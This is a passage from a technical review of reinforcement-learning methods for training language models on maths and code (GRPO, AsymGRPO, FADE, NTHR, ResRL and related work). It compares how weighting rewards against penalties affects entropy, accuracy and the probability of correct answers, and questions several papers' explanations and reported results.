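m₊/m₋ = ((1 − p)/p)^(β₊ + β₋ − 1)

The positive and negative masses are equal whenever the exponents add up to 1. Exponents of 0.9 and 0.4 add up to 1.3, so rewards outweigh penalties on hard prompts and penalties outweigh rewards on easy ones. When one answer in eight is correct, the positive mass is 1.8 times the negative mass, and the ratio is reversed when seven are correct. In Weighted-REINFORCE, by contrast, penalties dominate most on the hardest prompts.

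### The isolation experiments

To separate the effects of the two exponents, Gu and colleagues started from REINFORCE and set one exponent to 0.5 while keeping the other at 0. They call the runs Pos-Only and Neg-Only, but both train on correct and incorrect answers, and each changes the formula for only one side. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B (in non-thinking mode) on MATH with groups of eight.

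Pos-Only kept entropy higher than REINFORCE did throughout training and reached higher test accuracy. The share of prompts with no correct answer fell as β₊ increased, so the policy was solving problems on which REINFORCE had failed. Neg-Only also reached higher test accuracy than REINFORCE, although its entropy was lower. Adding an entropy bonus to REINFORCE raised entropy, but accuracy stayed below that of Pos-Only and the share of unsolved prompts hardly changed.

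Gu and colleagues conclude that Pos-Only adds "productive" entropy and that Neg-Only removes "noisy" entropy. They assigned these labels after seeing that accuracy rose in both cases, so the labels don't predict which changes in entropy will help. The runs do show that accuracy can improve whether entropy rises or falls.

They also measured how much more probable the correct answers became with each update. This gain grew as β₋ rose from 0 to 0.5, but at 0.75 it was smaller than under REINFORCE. They attribute the growth to weaker penalties on hard prompts, which do less damage to the steps that correct and incorrect answers share. They argue that at 0.75 these penalties are too weak to move the policy away from its common mistakes.

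### Why Neg-Only lowered entropy

The lower entropy under Neg-Only is consistent with the sweep by Tang and colleagues, which found that larger penalties raise entropy, if penalties are measured by average negative mass, although the two results seem to conflict. Neg-Only cuts the penalty on each failure from 1 to 0.38 when one answer in eight is correct and raises it to 2.65 when seven are. It removes the penalty when all eight are wrong, because the formula gives zero at p = 0. If every number of correct answers from zero to eight were equally common, the average negative mass would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, so Neg-Only would weaken the penalties overall.

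The shift between prompts matters as well. It shows in the large-group multiplier on ∇p, which is simply the weight of a correct answer plus the size of the penalty on an incorrect one:

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Pos-Only | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | Higher than REINFORCE |
| Neg-Only | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Lower than REINFORCE |
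| GRPO | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 | – |
| GRPO, rewards reversed | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Lower than GRPO |
| GRPO, penalties reversed | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | Higher than GRPO |

The last two rows come from a test in which Gu and colleagues reversed how the weights on one side depend on the solve rate, for instance by giving a correct answer √(p/(1 − p)) instead of √((1 − p)/p). In all four comparisons, the method that puts more emphasis on hard prompts had higher entropy. This is what the entropy rule for single tokens suggests. Raising the solve rate concentrates the policy further on an easy prompt, where its most likely answers are mostly right, but spreads probability out on a hard prompt, where they are mostly wrong. This argument applies to the weights of both correct and incorrect answers.

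The proof that Gu and colleagues give leads to a similar condition. They approximate the change in entropy as −η times the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. Under this approximation, Pos-Only raises entropy and Neg-Only lowers it if the following quantity is positive:

κ = average over groups of p(1 − p) · d · log(p/(1 − p))

Here d is the average log-probability per token of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. The logarithm is positive on easy prompts and negative on hard ones, so κ is positive when the policy's extra confidence in correct answers comes mostly from easy prompts. Over the first 20 training steps, κ was positive on all three models measured, ranging from 0.002 to 0.016.

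However, the approximation does not explain the sweep by Tang and colleagues, in which entropy rose. The approximation predicts that doubling every penalty lowers entropy wherever the policy is more confident in its correct answers. The shift in emphasis also predicts a fall, because doubling the penalties in GRPO puts more weight on easy prompts. Both predictions assume fresh rollouts, but Tang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch, so stale rollouts are a likely reason for the difference.

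The proof also leaves out groups whose answers all get the same grade, although the exponents greatly change the weights in these groups. REINFORCE gives every answer in such a group a weight of +1 or −1. Neg-Only sets the weight to zero when all answers are wrong, and Pos-Only does so when all are right. Xiong and colleagues had found that dropping groups with no correct answers was the most useful single change to REINFORCE, so dropping them may account for much of Neg-Only's gain in accuracy.

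Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect also complicate the reversal test. Both reversed versions scored below GRPO and got worse late in training, and Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's weights vary with the solve rate in the right direction. But the reversed formulas are undefined for these groups, so the researchers filled in a value by extending the curve in a straight line, which gives 3.56 for groups of eight. With the rewards reversed, every answer in an all-correct group gets +3.56, and with the penalties reversed, every answer in an all-incorrect group gets −3.56. GRPO gives all of these answers zero. The large weights carry no information about which answers are better, and they alone could have caused the decline.

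### Results for the AsymGRPO of Gu and colleagues

The main comparison used Qwen3-4B, which averaged 46.9 percent on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Average accuracy after training was

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 53.7 |
| Neg-Only | 54.5 |
| Pos-Only | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 56.5 |
| AsymGRPO, both exponents 0.7 | 57.1 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1 |
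| GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 1.28 | 58.8 |
| AsymGRPO, exponents 0.9 and 0.4 | 59.4 |

AsymGRPO scores 2.9 points higher than GRPO, but only 0.6 points higher than GRPO with a higher clipping limit. Raising the clipping limit therefore gives most of the gain over GRPO without changing how answers are weighted.

Much of the apparent sensitivity to the choice of exponents is probably variation between runs. When Gu and colleagues raised β₋ from 0.4 to 0.5 and kept β₊ at 0.9, the average dropped from 59.4 to 56.6. That change raises the largest penalty in a group of eight only from 2.18 to 2.65, which is unlikely to lower the average by nearly three points. If much of the drop is variation between runs, the best setting's score is also partly luck, because they compared the settings on the same kind of benchmark scores that they report. The gains on two other models are more reassuring.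 AsymGRPO beat GRPO by 2.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and by 2.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

Dr. GRPO scored 4.4 points higher than REINFORCE, and this gap is more informative than the ranking at the top. Both methods have a constant multiplier, so their expected updates on fresh rollouts point in the same direction, and all runs used the same rule for combining tokens. But Dr. GRPO also subtracts the group mean, which reduces noise and zeroes out groups whose answers all received the same grade. In this experiment, that subtraction raised the score over REINFORCE by more than any choice of exponents raised it over Dr. GRPO.

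### Stronger penalties in long training runs

Decugis and colleagues use the name AsymGRPO for a different method, a version of Dr. GRPO that divides negative advantages by δ. A δ of 0.5 doubles the penalties on every prompt. They tested it in much longer runs, on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning it on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. At the start of these runs, the models solved about 30 and 50 percent of their training problems.

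On the 7-billion-parameter model, δ above 1, which weakens the penalties, made entropy collapse quickly. Values below 1 kept it higher and made both the reward and pass@1 rise faster early on, but the reward later declined and mean-centred GRPO caught up. Decugis and colleagues give benchmark scores only for δ = 0.5. In percent, they were

| Benchmark | GRPO, k = 1 | δ = 0.5, k = 1 | GRPO, k = 100 | δ = 0.5, k = 100 |
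|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 68.3 | 66.0 |

LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and the AIME problems test whether training on code carries over to mathematics. Doubling the penalties raised pass@1 on three of the four benchmarks and lowered pass@100 on all of them. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite, with heavier penalties helping most at large k.

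The length of training may explain the difference, since the δ = 0.5 run took 40,000 steps to level off on LiveCodeBench v5. Unlike Weighted-REINFORCE, a δ of 0.5 also shifts emphasis towards easy prompts, which tends to narrow a policy. Higher entropy did not preserve pass@100 here, and Decugis and colleagues found no correlation across their methods between a policy's entropy and either its pass@100 or its learning speed.

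Their entropy formula can't explain the collapse at δ above 1, because its term for unequal masses fails for fresh rollouts and has the wrong sign. The collapse may come from the old rollouts that their asynchronous training system uses.

### Updates that collapse to a single direction

To find out why the gains from heavy penalties didn't last, Decugis and colleagues examined how training had changed the model's weights. They focused on the output head, the final matrix, which turns the model's internal state h into a logit for each token. Any change to this matrix is a sum of simple parts of the form s · u · vᵀ, where s is a size and u and v are directions. One such part changes the logits by

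Δz = s · (v · h) · u

The pattern u sets how much each token's logit moves relative to the others, and it is the same at every position. The model's state determines only the number v · h, which scales this pattern. If one part makes up nearly the whole change, training has mainly added one fixed adjustment to the output head, applied more or less strongly depending on the state. Decugis and colleagues call this rank-1 collapse and measure it by the largest part's share of the squared size of the change.

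| Run | Output head's share of the total weight change | Largest part's share of the head's change |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mean-centred GRPO | under 10% | 62% |
| 7B, δ = 0.5 | 88.5% | 96% |
| 7B, δ = 0.3 | about 97% | about 78% |
| 32B, mean-centred GRPO | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 32B, δ = 0.8 | 4.0% | 45.6% |

After 500 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model, one part made up more than 80 percent of the change under every method. The change later spread out in the sign-balanced runs but stayed concentrated in the runs with extra penalties. The effect was weaker on the larger model, but δ was also closer to 1 there, so model size may not be the reason.

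One experiment tested whether the concentration of changes in the last layers mattered by periodically moving the last four layers back towards their starting values. With heavy penalties (δ = 0.5), this erased most of the gains and returned pass@1 to its level before training, so most of what the model had learned was evidently in its last layers. Mean-centred GRPO benefited from the same treatment.

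Decugis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the diversity of failures. They argue that correct solutions to a problem resemble each other while incorrect ones fail in many ways, so averaging over many failures cancels their differences and leaves only what they have in common. In support, they found that the model's internal states were 2.4 to 4.4 times as correlated across correct answers as across incorrect ones, once they had removed the main shared direction. They say this direction suppresses tokens unrelated to code, such as Chinese or Russian words.

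But this explanation has a problem. On fresh rollouts, the average gradient over a prompt's incorrect answers is −p/q times the average over its correct answers. The two averages therefore contain the same directions in the same proportions, however diverse the incorrect answers are. Doubling the penalties can make the expected update for a prompt larger but can't lower its rank. The collapse would have to come from noise, old rollouts or the shift in emphasis towards easy prompts.

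A check that the paper presents as confirmation is also evidence against its claim. It compares the average over 54,700 tokens from incorrect answers with the average over 8,968 tokens from correct ones, again without the shared direction. If only independent noise remained, the first average would be 0.40 times the size of the second because it covers more tokens. The measured ratio was between 0.73 and 0.79, so the incorrect answers cancelled out less than independent noise would have.

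### FADE

Decugis and colleagues conclude that no fixed weighting suits a whole run, and propose one that adapts. FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) gives

- each correct answer the weight (1 − p)^(α − 1) · (1 − p)
- each incorrect answer the weight −(1 − p)^(α − 1) · p/δ

The common factor shifts emphasis towards hard prompts when α is above 1, and δ sets the extra weight on penalties. Both depend on the state of training:

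α = 3(1 − p̂)/(2p̂), limited to the range from 1 to 3

δ = 1 + Ĥ − H*, limited to the range from 0.3 to 1

Here p̂ and Ĥ are running averages of the solve rate and the entropy over all prompts, and H* is a target entropy. Setting H* to half the initial entropy worked best. α is 3 while the solve rate is below a third, and falls to 1.5 at 50 percent and 1 at 60 percent. Rewards and penalties have equal mass until entropy drops below the target, and then the penalties grow to as much as 3.3 times their normal size.

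Changing α and δ changes the multiplier on ∇p, which can shift the emphasis toward hard or easy prompts. With α = 3 and δ = 1, a prompt that the policy solves 10 percent of the time counts 81 times as much as one it solves 90 percent of the time. With α = 1 and δ = 0.3, the easy prompt counts 2.5 times as much as the hard one.

Updates from hard prompts are noisy, so it isn't obvious that training should start with them. Decugis and colleagues calculate that if prompts of every difficulty were equally informative, the best choice would be α = 1, which is plain mean-centred GRPO. When the average solve rate is 50 percent, raising α to 3 helps only if prompts with a solve rate of 25 percent are at least 2.25 times as informative as average ones. FADE lowers α over time because fewer hard prompts are left to learn from as the policy improves.

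They compared FADE with fixed weightings on both models. One of these, Power α = 2, is the same formula with α held at 2 and δ at 1. Another gives a correct answer (1 − p)² and an incorrect one −p², so that rewards are largest on hard prompts and penalties on easy ones. Each cell shows pass@1 and pass@100, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | Power α = 2 | (1 − p)² and −p² | FADE, H* = 1.0 |
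|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 / 62.5 | 40.3 / 66.0 | 40.0 / 64.9 | 40.7 / 68.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 37.9 / 81.4 | 41.8 / 77.9 | 41.1 / 86.1 | 44.5 / 83.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 24.6 / 68.3 | 26.6 / 64.9 | 27.4 / 66.6 | 28.6 / 68.3 |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 62.0 / 83.7 | 61.2 / 82.9 | 62.8 / 83.3 | 63.1 / 85.3 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 58.4 / 94.9 | 41.2 / 91.7 | 70.3 / 93.3 | 64.6 / 93.3 |
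| 32B, AIME 2025 | 46.1 / 80.0 | 27.4 / 84.6 | 58.7 / 83.3 | 52.7 / 83.1 |

FADE scores best on LiveCodeBench v6 at both sizes and beats GRPO at k = 1 in every row. But its lead over the best fixed weighting is small on code, and the third weighting beats it by about six points on both AIME sets at k = 1 on the 32-billion-parameter model. These tables don't support the abstract's claim that FADE has the best trade-off between accuracy and diversity at every k.

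FADE's speed advantage also depends on which weighting it is compared with. On LiveCodeBench v5, the smaller model reached its best pass@1 after 30,000 steps with FADE and after 50,000 with Power α = 2, the 20,000-step advantage that Decugis and colleagues report. But the weighting with (1 − p)² and −p² reached the same 56.1 percent as FADE after 20,000 steps.

In ablations of FADE on the smaller model, entropy collapsed without the adaptive δ, and the policy lost diversity without α. This suggests that the stronger penalties mainly slow the fall in entropy, although the paper describes them as a switch to exploitation. Letting entropy control both settings lowered pass@10 and pass@100, and so did a fixed schedule fitted to the adaptive values. That schedule lowers α only from 2.0 to 1.92 and δ from 1.0 to 0.80, so FADE seems to have stayed fairly close to Power α = 2 on this model. On LiveCodeBench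 v6, Power α = 2 alone provides 2.9 of FADE's 3.3-point gain over GRPO at k = 1, and 3.5 of the 5.7 points at k = 100. Most of the benefit there comes from the emphasis on hard prompts rather than the extra penalties.

Varying FADE's target entropy, H*, also tests whether rank-1 collapse does harm. A higher target triggers the heavy penalties sooner. Late in training, the largest component made up 54 percent of the output head's change with H* = 0.5, 88 percent with 1.0 and 91 percent with 1.3. Performance on AIME 2025, which is outside programming, improved as the target rose. Pass@1 went from 27.8 to 28.6 and then 31.3 percent, and pass@100 from 67.5 to 68.3 and then 70.7 percent. On AIME 2024, pass@100 was highest at the middle target. A collapsed update can therefore accompany good results on new kinds of problem, at least when training starts with balanced weights.

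The third fixed weighting's strong results are consistent with those of Gu and colleagues. Its ratio of positive to negative mass is (1 − p)/p, so it gives more total weight to correct answers on hard prompts and to incorrect answers on easy ones. Their best AsymGRPO setting also favours the rarer outcome in a group in this way. No published run compares this pattern with the opposite one, used in Weighted-REINFORCE, on the same model and data.

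## Incorrect answers that share steps with correct ones

Because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, a mistake in the tenth step of a solution also penalises the nine valid steps before it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an answer that succeeds because of one good step is also rewarded for its preamble and filler. Correct answers to the same prompt often share valid steps with the incorrect one, so a single update may both reward and penalise those steps. This overlap could matter more when incorrect answers are penalised more heavily.

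### When the signals on a shared opening cancel

Suppose the policy begins a solution with one of two set-ups, each half the time. The sound one leads to the right answer half the time, and the flawed one never does. In a typical group of eight, the sound set-up then appears in two correct and two incorrect answers, and the flawed one in four incorrect answers. With mean-centred rewards, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25, so the total weights are

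- sound set-up: 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1
- flawed set-up: 4 × (−0.25) = −1

The sound set-up gains probability even though half the answers that used it failed. Penalty-only training also raises its probability here. With a weight of −1 per failure, the sound set-up gets −2 and the flawed one −4. Because the two set-ups are equally likely, only the difference between their totals matters, and it is 2 under both kinds of training.

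Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, derive the general rule. If k rollouts start with the same tokens and a share s of them is correct, GRPO gives those tokens a total weight of

k · (s − m) / σ

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards and penalties cancel exactly when the rollouts with this opening succeed as often as the whole group. They always cancel on tokens that every rollout shares. The rule assumes one update per batch and equal weight for all tokens. The original GRPO's division by answer length breaks the second condition and leaves the cancellation incomplete.

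A correct answer's opening can also lose probability. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and three answers share an opening but only one of them is correct. With mean-centred rewards, the opening's total weight is 3 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −0.5. Lowering its probability is right if other openings succeed more often, but three rollouts give a poor estimate of that. An opening that leads to success 60 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of producing at most one success in three attempts.

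Even an accurate estimate can make the policy abandon a good first step too early. Sullivan and Koller trained GPT-2, a small older model, on a toy task with four left-or-right choices. One path earned 1, the other paths with the same first choice earned −1, and all others earned 0.7. With GRPO, the model found the best path early on but never took it in the last 50 training steps, because the first choice had a low average reward while the model still made the later choices unreliably. When they divided each token's weight by the number of rollouts that shared it, the model took the best path 75 percent of the time.

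They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found shared openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers. An opening counts as shared even if it is only one token long, so this doesn't mean that whole steps recur word for word. More often, two answers contain the same step in different words or in different places, and the effect of one on the other then depends on the model's internal states.

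### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how an update changes the probability of correct answers. They sampled eight answers per question and kept the questions with mixed results. For each question, they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and computed

Δ = average over the correct answers y of [ log π_new(y | x) − log π_old(y | x) ]

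On all three small models they tested, Δ was close to zero or negative for some questions, and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B it was negative for a considerable share. They call it lazy likelihood displacement when training lowers the probability of correct answers or raises it by less than some small amount. For many of the worst-affected questions, Δ was several times larger when they removed the penalties. But on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Δ was smaller for some questions without the penalties.

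The questions with the smallest gains had incorrect answers that were almost right. Deng, Ren and colleagues explain this by looking at the gradients of the output head. To first order, an update on a token with internal state h₁ changes the log-probability of a token with state h₂ in proportion to

⟨h₁, h₂⟩ · ⟨e₁ − π₁, e₂ − π₂⟩

The first factor is large when the two contexts are similar. The second depends on the prediction error e − π at each position, where e is a vector with a one for the sampled token and zeros elsewhere, and π is the vector of predicted probabilities. If the same token was sampled at both positions and had a probability of 0.5 at each, the second factor is between 0.25 and 0.5. If the probability was 0.99 at each, the factor is at most 0.0002. A penalty on an uncertain token in a failed answer therefore also lowers the probability of the same token at a similar point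 in a correct answer.

Summing these products over all pairs of tokens gives a score for each question. The ten highest-scoring questions included five or six of the ten with the smallest Δ, compared with about two for a random ranking.

This mechanism can lower the probability of correct answers in a single group, but it should not do so on average. In the example with two set-ups, the two failures with the sound one push it down, while the four failures with the flawed one push it up. More generally, the identity p · g₊ = −q · g₋ gives

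⟨g₊, g₋⟩ = −(p/q) · ‖g₊‖²

which is never positive. With fresh rollouts and small gradient steps, penalties on a prompt's incorrect answers therefore raise the probability of its correct ones on average, or leave it unchanged. A consistent displacement needs a further cause, such as large steps or sampling at a temperature below 1. The optimiser is another candidate. Adam's first step has much the same size whatever the gradient, so a step spent entirely on the correct answers would raise their probability most.

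### NTHR

Deng, Ren and colleagues propose a remedy called NTHR (negative token hidden reward). For each token in an incorrect answer, NTHR adds up the products above over all tokens in the group's correct answers. If the total exceeds a threshold, the token gets only a fraction of its normal penalty. To set the threshold, NTHR does the same calculation for the tokens in each correct answer, averages the totals within each answer, and bases the threshold on the lowest average.

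In one example, the question is how many odd numbers are among the primes below 30. A failed answer lists the primes correctly but omits 29 when it selects the odd ones, so it gives 8 instead of 9. The high-scoring tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the answer's correct steps. In the one-update test, removing the penalties on high-scoring tokens raised Δ consistently, and by more than removing them from the same number of random tokens.

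They then trained several models on MATH and generated one answer per test problem, always choosing the most probable token. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was

| Model | Before training | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

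Two of the benchmarks are very small, so a few problems can noticeably change these averages. The gain on the 3-billion-parameter model comes almost entirely from solving five more of the 40 AMC problems and one more of the 30 AIME problems. On the larger MATH500 and Olympiad sets, NTHR scored 1.0 and 3.1 points lower than GRPO.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained without any penalties averaged 39.8 percent, lower than with GRPO, even though removing penalties had raised the probability of correct answers most on many questions. A larger Δ therefore doesn't necessarily mean better training.

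Other methods try to find the error. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, which looks for the first wrong step using a process reward model, a second network that grades individual steps. VPPO rewards everything before that step and penalises the rest. *R³L* (2026) compares an attempt with a retry that branches off at a chosen turn, and excludes the turns before the branch from the update.

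### Collapse in search agents

The strongest claim about lazy likelihood displacement concerns models that learn to use a search engine. Such a model writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. GRPO training often collapses in this setting. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, tracked the probability of correct answers during training. The probability stayed flat at first while the reward rose, then declined slowly from about step 60 while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew, and training collapsed.

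They describe this as a "death spiral". Penalties make correct answers less probable. Less probable tokens have larger prediction errors, which strengthen the effect of the next penalties. They also found that correct and incorrect answers overlapped more as training went on. By step 140, the first search in about 60 percent of incorrect answers returned the same documents as the first search in a correct one. Retrieved text adds to the problem because the model didn't write it and assigns lower probabilities to what it writes afterwards.

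But the overlap alone can't explain the decline. The total weight of good first searches under GRPO is positive if they are more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones, and zero if they are equally common in both. The larger prediction errors are a more plausible cause because they amplify whatever doesn't cancel.

Their remedy, LLDS, adds a term to the loss that penalises falls in token probability. The penalty applies only to answers with a positive or zero advantage, and only when a whole action, such as a search query, has become less probable. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen2.5 models, and LLDS prevented the collapse on each of them. At a twentieth of its usual strength, LLDS only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LLDS averaged 48.3 percent accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks. The best GRPO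 checkpoint before collapse averaged 39.6 percent, a figure they took from earlier work.

These results show that LLDS stabilises training, but they are weaker evidence about what causes the collapse, because LLDS also limits how far the policy can move in a step, which could prevent a collapse with a different cause.

### ResRL

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, published in May 2026, apply the same idea to training with heavy penalties. They start from Weighted-REINFORCE's small rewards, multiplying GRPO's positive advantages by 0.1, and then reduce the penalties on tokens whose contexts resemble those in correct answers. For each prompt, ResRL works as follows:

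1. Take the model's internal state at every token, a vector of d numbers, from the second-to-last layer. Normalise each vector and subtract the average over the correct answers.
2. Sample up to 4,096 vectors from the correct answers and use singular value decomposition to find the 64 directions in which they vary most. These directions span the "positive subspace".
3. For each token in an incorrect answer, compute the residual R = ‖x − Px‖² / d, where x is its vector and P projects onto the subspace. The residual is the part of the vector that the correct answers' directions can't account for.
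4. Rescale the residuals within the group to a value z between 0 and 1, with cut-offs that limit the influence of outliers.
5. Multiply the token's penalty by ω = ξ + (1 − ξ)z, where ξ is the smallest weight allowed.

With ξ = 0.2, for example, a token with z = 0.25 keeps 40 percent of its penalty. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, the token's advantage changes from −0.58 to −0.23, while each correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 × 1.73 = +0.17.

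The residual depends on the context and not on the chosen token, which is a weakness. At the point where a failed answer departs from a correct one, both have the same preceding text and therefore the same internal state. If that state lies in the positive subspace, ResRL weakens the penalty on the token where the failed answer went wrong. Lin and colleagues' derivation uses the same two-factor product as NTHR but bounds only the context factor and leaves out the prediction errors. NTHR keeps both factors, so it can distinguish between different tokens at the same point.

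Lin and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and averaged the accuracy of 16 answers per problem (Avg@16) over six mathematics benchmarks. They compared ResRL with FlowRL, another method designed to preserve variety, and with a baseline that they call NSR but that is Weighted-REINFORCE:

| Model | GRPO | FlowRL | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
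| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The 9.4 percent gain over NSR in the ResRL abstract is the relative gain on Qwen3-4B, equal to 4.9 points. On the other two models, ResRL scored 1.1 and 2.8 points higher than NSR. Averaged over two years of the AIME and AMC23, Qwen3-4B's Pass@128 was 7.0 percent higher with ResRL than with Weighted-REINFORCE.

ResRL did worse than other methods on some benchmarks, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 50.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 55.4 for Weighted-REINFORCE. With Qwen3-4B, it ended at 77.8 percent on MATH500, the same as the model's score before training, while FlowRL reached 84.7. ResRL also did well outside mathematics, with a rating of 1,470 on Codeforces programming problems, against 1,341 for Weighted-REINFORCE.

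In the ablations, 64 directions gave the best and most stable results. With only 8, the subspace missed much of what correct answers have in common. With 128 or more, it also included directions specific to errors, and the gradients became erratic. Using the last layer instead of the second-to-last lowered accuracy, and skipping the normalisation and centring lowered it sharply. Sampling 2,048 vectors was slightly worse than sampling 4,096, and sampling more than 4,096 did not help.

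None of these runs tests whether the choice of tokens matters. ResRL's weights never exceed 1, so they also reduce the total penalty, and that reduction alone might improve Weighted-REINFORCE. Shuffling the weights among the tokens would separate the effect of the token choice from the effect of the smaller penalty.

### The cancellation hypothesis

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the overlap between correct and incorrect answers is useful. They compared token probabilities before and after single GRPO steps. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved against the sign of the answer's advantage, and the shares of tokens that became more or less likely were almost the same in correct and incorrect answers. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained on correct answers alone.

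Tokens influenced each other most when they were copies of the same token and the policy was unsure about them, as the product of context and prediction error suggests. When the researchers left such copies out of an update, the token they were examining gained less in about 75 percent of cases. Leaving out random tokens had this effect in 50 percent of cases, the rate expected by chance.

According to their hypothesis, rewards and penalties cancel on whatever correct and incorrect answers have in common, so the update mostly reinforces what distinguishes the correct ones. Let mᵢ measure how strongly rollout i contains some feature, and m̄ be the group average. Because the advantages sum to zero, the total push on the feature is

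Σ Aᵢ mᵢ = Σ Aᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)

This sum is zero if the feature is equally common in correct and incorrect answers. Sullivan and Koller's rule is the special case in which the feature is an identical opening.

To test whether the remaining signal is useful, Cheng and colleagues estimated the value of individual tokens by sampling continuations from just before and just after each token and comparing the success rates. Tokens that GRPO had boosted were more valuable than tokens it had suppressed, in both correct and incorrect answers. This difference in value grew with the number of rollouts per prompt, and it shrank or reversed when nearly all answers had the same grade. Training on correct answers alone mostly boosted template and formatting tokens, while GRPO shifted the emphasis to nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

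They then changed how the trainer forms its batches. One change keeps all rollouts for a prompt in the same update, and the other waits until a batch has enough correct and incorrect answers. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was

| Model | GRPO | Same-prompt batches | Balanced batches | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
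| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The large gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is partly due to a GRPO run that collapsed. Balanced batches also discard surplus rollouts, so they need more sampling for each update. In a further test, putting correct and incorrect answers into separate updates made training much worse. This fits the hypothesis, but separating the answers also means the second update uses rollouts sampled before the first.

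### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both accounts use the same formula for how tokens influence each other, but they measure success differently. Deng, Ren and colleagues look at how much more probable whole correct answers become, while Cheng and colleagues look at which tokens become more probable. A correct answer can gain less probability under GRPO than under correct-only training simply because GRPO doesn't reward its formatting. Some of what Deng, Ren and colleagues count as displacement may therefore be the cancellation that Cheng and colleagues consider useful.

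The balance of weights also affects how much the update randomly shifts tokens that are irrelevant to correctness. If two wordings are equally likely and the choice between them doesn't affect correctness, mean-centred weights still push the logit of one wording up or down at random. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, this push has a standard deviation of 0.61. Penalties of −1 on the six failures double it to 1.22, while the useful part of the update stays about the same size. Under heavy penalties, more of the push on irrelevant shared tokens therefore has to cancel out over several steps, and the policy changes in the meantime.

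Cancellation therefore seems to describe GRPO well when each update contains mixed groups. Displacement is a greater risk with Weighted-REINFORCE, which Lin and colleagues used to test ResRL, because its small rewards offset little of the penalties. The search agents are harder to classify because they collapsed under ordinary GRPO, although their low token probabilities would make any imbalance larger. A direct test would be to estimate the value of the tokens that NTHR spares. If they are no more valuable than other tokens, sparing them only discards part of the comparison between correct and incorrect answers.

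### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

In the extreme case, the penalised answer contains no mistake. One of the failed answers that Deng, Ren and colleagues examined had the right result in the wrong format. Rule-based checkers can also fail to recognise equivalent answers written in different notation or units, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

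*TinyV* (2025) used two language models to re-examine answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and counted an answer as correct only if both models judged it correct. Of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. The checker most often rejected correct answers because of differences in language, formatting and notation.

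As a policy solves a prompt more often, a larger share of the answers the checker rejects are actually correct. Suppose a checker rejects 5 percent of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If the policy solves a prompt 20 percent of the time, about 1 percent of the rejected answers are correct. If it solves the prompt 95 percent of the time, about half are. When all eight answers in a group are correct but the checker rejects one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 instead of zero.

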